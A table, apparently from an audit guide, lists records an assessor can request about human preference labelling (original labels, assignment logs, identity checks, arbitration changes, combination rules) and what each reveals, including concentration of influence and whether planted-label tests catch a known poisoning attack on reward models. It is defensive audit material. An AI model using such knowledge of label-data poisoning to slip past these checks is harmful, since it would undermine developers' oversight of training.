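| Record to request | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|
| Every original label, with labeller, item, time and order of responses | Agreement, speed, and whether later processing changed any labels |
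| The author of each prompt and the source of each response | Whether anyone labelled items they had written |
| Assignment logs, including skipped and reassigned items | Whether assignment was random and whether anyone selected their items |
| Each person's share by dataset, topic, batch and training weight | The largest shares and the effective number of labellers |
| The same shares for reviewers, arbitrators, vendors and AI judges | Whether control is concentrated somewhere other than among labellers |
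| Results of identity checks and lists of linked accounts | Whether one person worked through several accounts |
| The overlap set and the method used to choose it | Whether labellers could predict which items others would see |
| Results on gold and repeated items | Whether the developer had enough items to detect a problem |
| Removed people and labels, with reasons | Whether filtering excluded a group or a point of view |
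| Original and final labels for every correction or arbitration | How often one person overruled several others |
| The rule for combining labels, with any reliability weights | Whether some people had more influence than their share suggests |
| Instructions, pay terms, working hours and chat messages about specific items | Shared causes of error |
| Reward models trained without selected groups, and results of planted-label tests | Whether the checks can find a known attack |
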